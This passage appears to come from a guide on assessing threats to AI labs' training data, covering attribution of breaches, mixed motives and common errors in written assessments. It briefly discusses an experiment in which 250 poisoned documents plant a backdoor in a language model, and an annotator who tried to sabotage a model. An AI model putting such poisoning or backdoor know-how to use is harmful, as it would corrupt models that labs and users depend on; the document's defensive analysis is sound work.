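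Possessing stolen files does not prove that a person stole them. They could have bought the files or received them from a partner, which is one reason the Lapsus$ claim about Mercor does little to establish who was responsible. Details of the break-in that the victim has never published would be better evidence, though a partner or an employee of the victim could also know them.

States sometimes pose as other groups when they attack. In April 2015, attackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air while claiming to be supporters of Islamic State. Ten years later, the French government publicly attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. A state that damaged a lab's data could claim to be an anti-AI group, and many people would believe the claim because such groups openly say they want to damage AI models.

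An investigator should ask what someone gains by claiming responsibility for an attack. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face was more credible than a criminal's boast because it embarrassed OpenAI and exposed the company to complaints. Vendors also have a reason to deny harm, because they want to keep their customers. If a vendor says an intruder changed nothing, a lab should ask whether the vendor checked.

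### Mixed motives

An attacker may have several motives. Linwei Ding took Google's files to build a start-up in China, and prosecutors also argued that he did it to benefit the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury accepted both arguments, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions. An assessor who had recorded the act and the motive separately could have changed a single entry after that ruling, rather than redoing an assessment that said only "state espionage".

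The annotator who spoke to Cox is a less serious example. This person was careless on some tasks and tried to harm the model on others. A reviewer would see a mix of random and consistently bad choices, with no clear line between laziness and sabotage.

Several people with different motives can also take part in the same attack. A criminal might steal a vendor's files for money and sell them to a government spy who wants to learn a lab's plans. An investigator could correctly call this a criminal theft and also say that a state obtained the files. Investigators should therefore report separately who took or changed the data, who directed or paid them, who received the result, and what each of them wanted. They may be almost certain about one answer and have no idea about another.

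### Common errors in threat assessments

Many mistakes are visible in the written assessment, so a reader can find them without knowing any secrets.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Confusing power with interest | The most capable state comes first for every goal, with no explanation of what it would gain from a vendor |
| Treating silence as proof | The assessor takes the lack of known cases to mean that there are none, or that the attackers are brilliant at hiding |
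| Counting one source several times | Several articles support a claim, but all of them rely on the same study or press release |
| Stretching an experiment | A number appears without the kind of model, data and behaviour it came from |
| False precision | A tiny difference between two scores decides which risk gets the money |
| Preparing only for the last attack | Most of the recommendations would have stopped the Mercor breach, and few concern staff or owners |
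| Blaming whoever benefits | The evidence against a suspect consists mainly of a motive |
| Suspecting a kind of person | Nationality, religion or dislike of AI appears as a warning sign, with no suspicious act |
| Keeping outdated findings | The assessment has no dates, or still relies on an early account that later evidence changed |

The experiment with 250 poisoned documents shows how one source can look like several. Nolan (2025) and Anand both describe it in articles for a general audience. An assessor who cited both articles along with Souly and colleagues' paper would seem to have three sources for the number, but all three rely on the same set of experiments. Anand also writes that no more than 250 tampered documents are needed to open a backdoor in a large language model, but leaves out limits on the result such as the small models and the very simple backdoor.

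Treating a lack of evidence as proof of tampering is harder to correct, because an assessor who believes skilled attackers leave no trace can explain away any search that finds nothing. It helps to ask what finding would lower the rating. If the assessor can't name one, the rating doesn't depend on evidence. For example, if a lab compared a thousand old deliveries with the vendor's original records and found no unexplained changes, the estimated chance of tampering should fall at least a little.

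The Ding case is an easy test of whether an assessment is up to date, because the espionage convictions no longer stand. The Department of Justice press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* accurately describes the January 2026 verdict, but anyone who read only that would think the convictions still stood. An assessor should recheck court cases before relying on them and give the date of each important finding.

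A second assessor can catch errors the first missed, provided they rate the attackers before seeing the first assessor's answers. If one puts the probability of state tampering at 0.001 and the other at 0.05, averaging the two would hide their disagreement, which is the most useful result. The lab should ask both for their reasons and check whether the two figures would lead it to different decisions.
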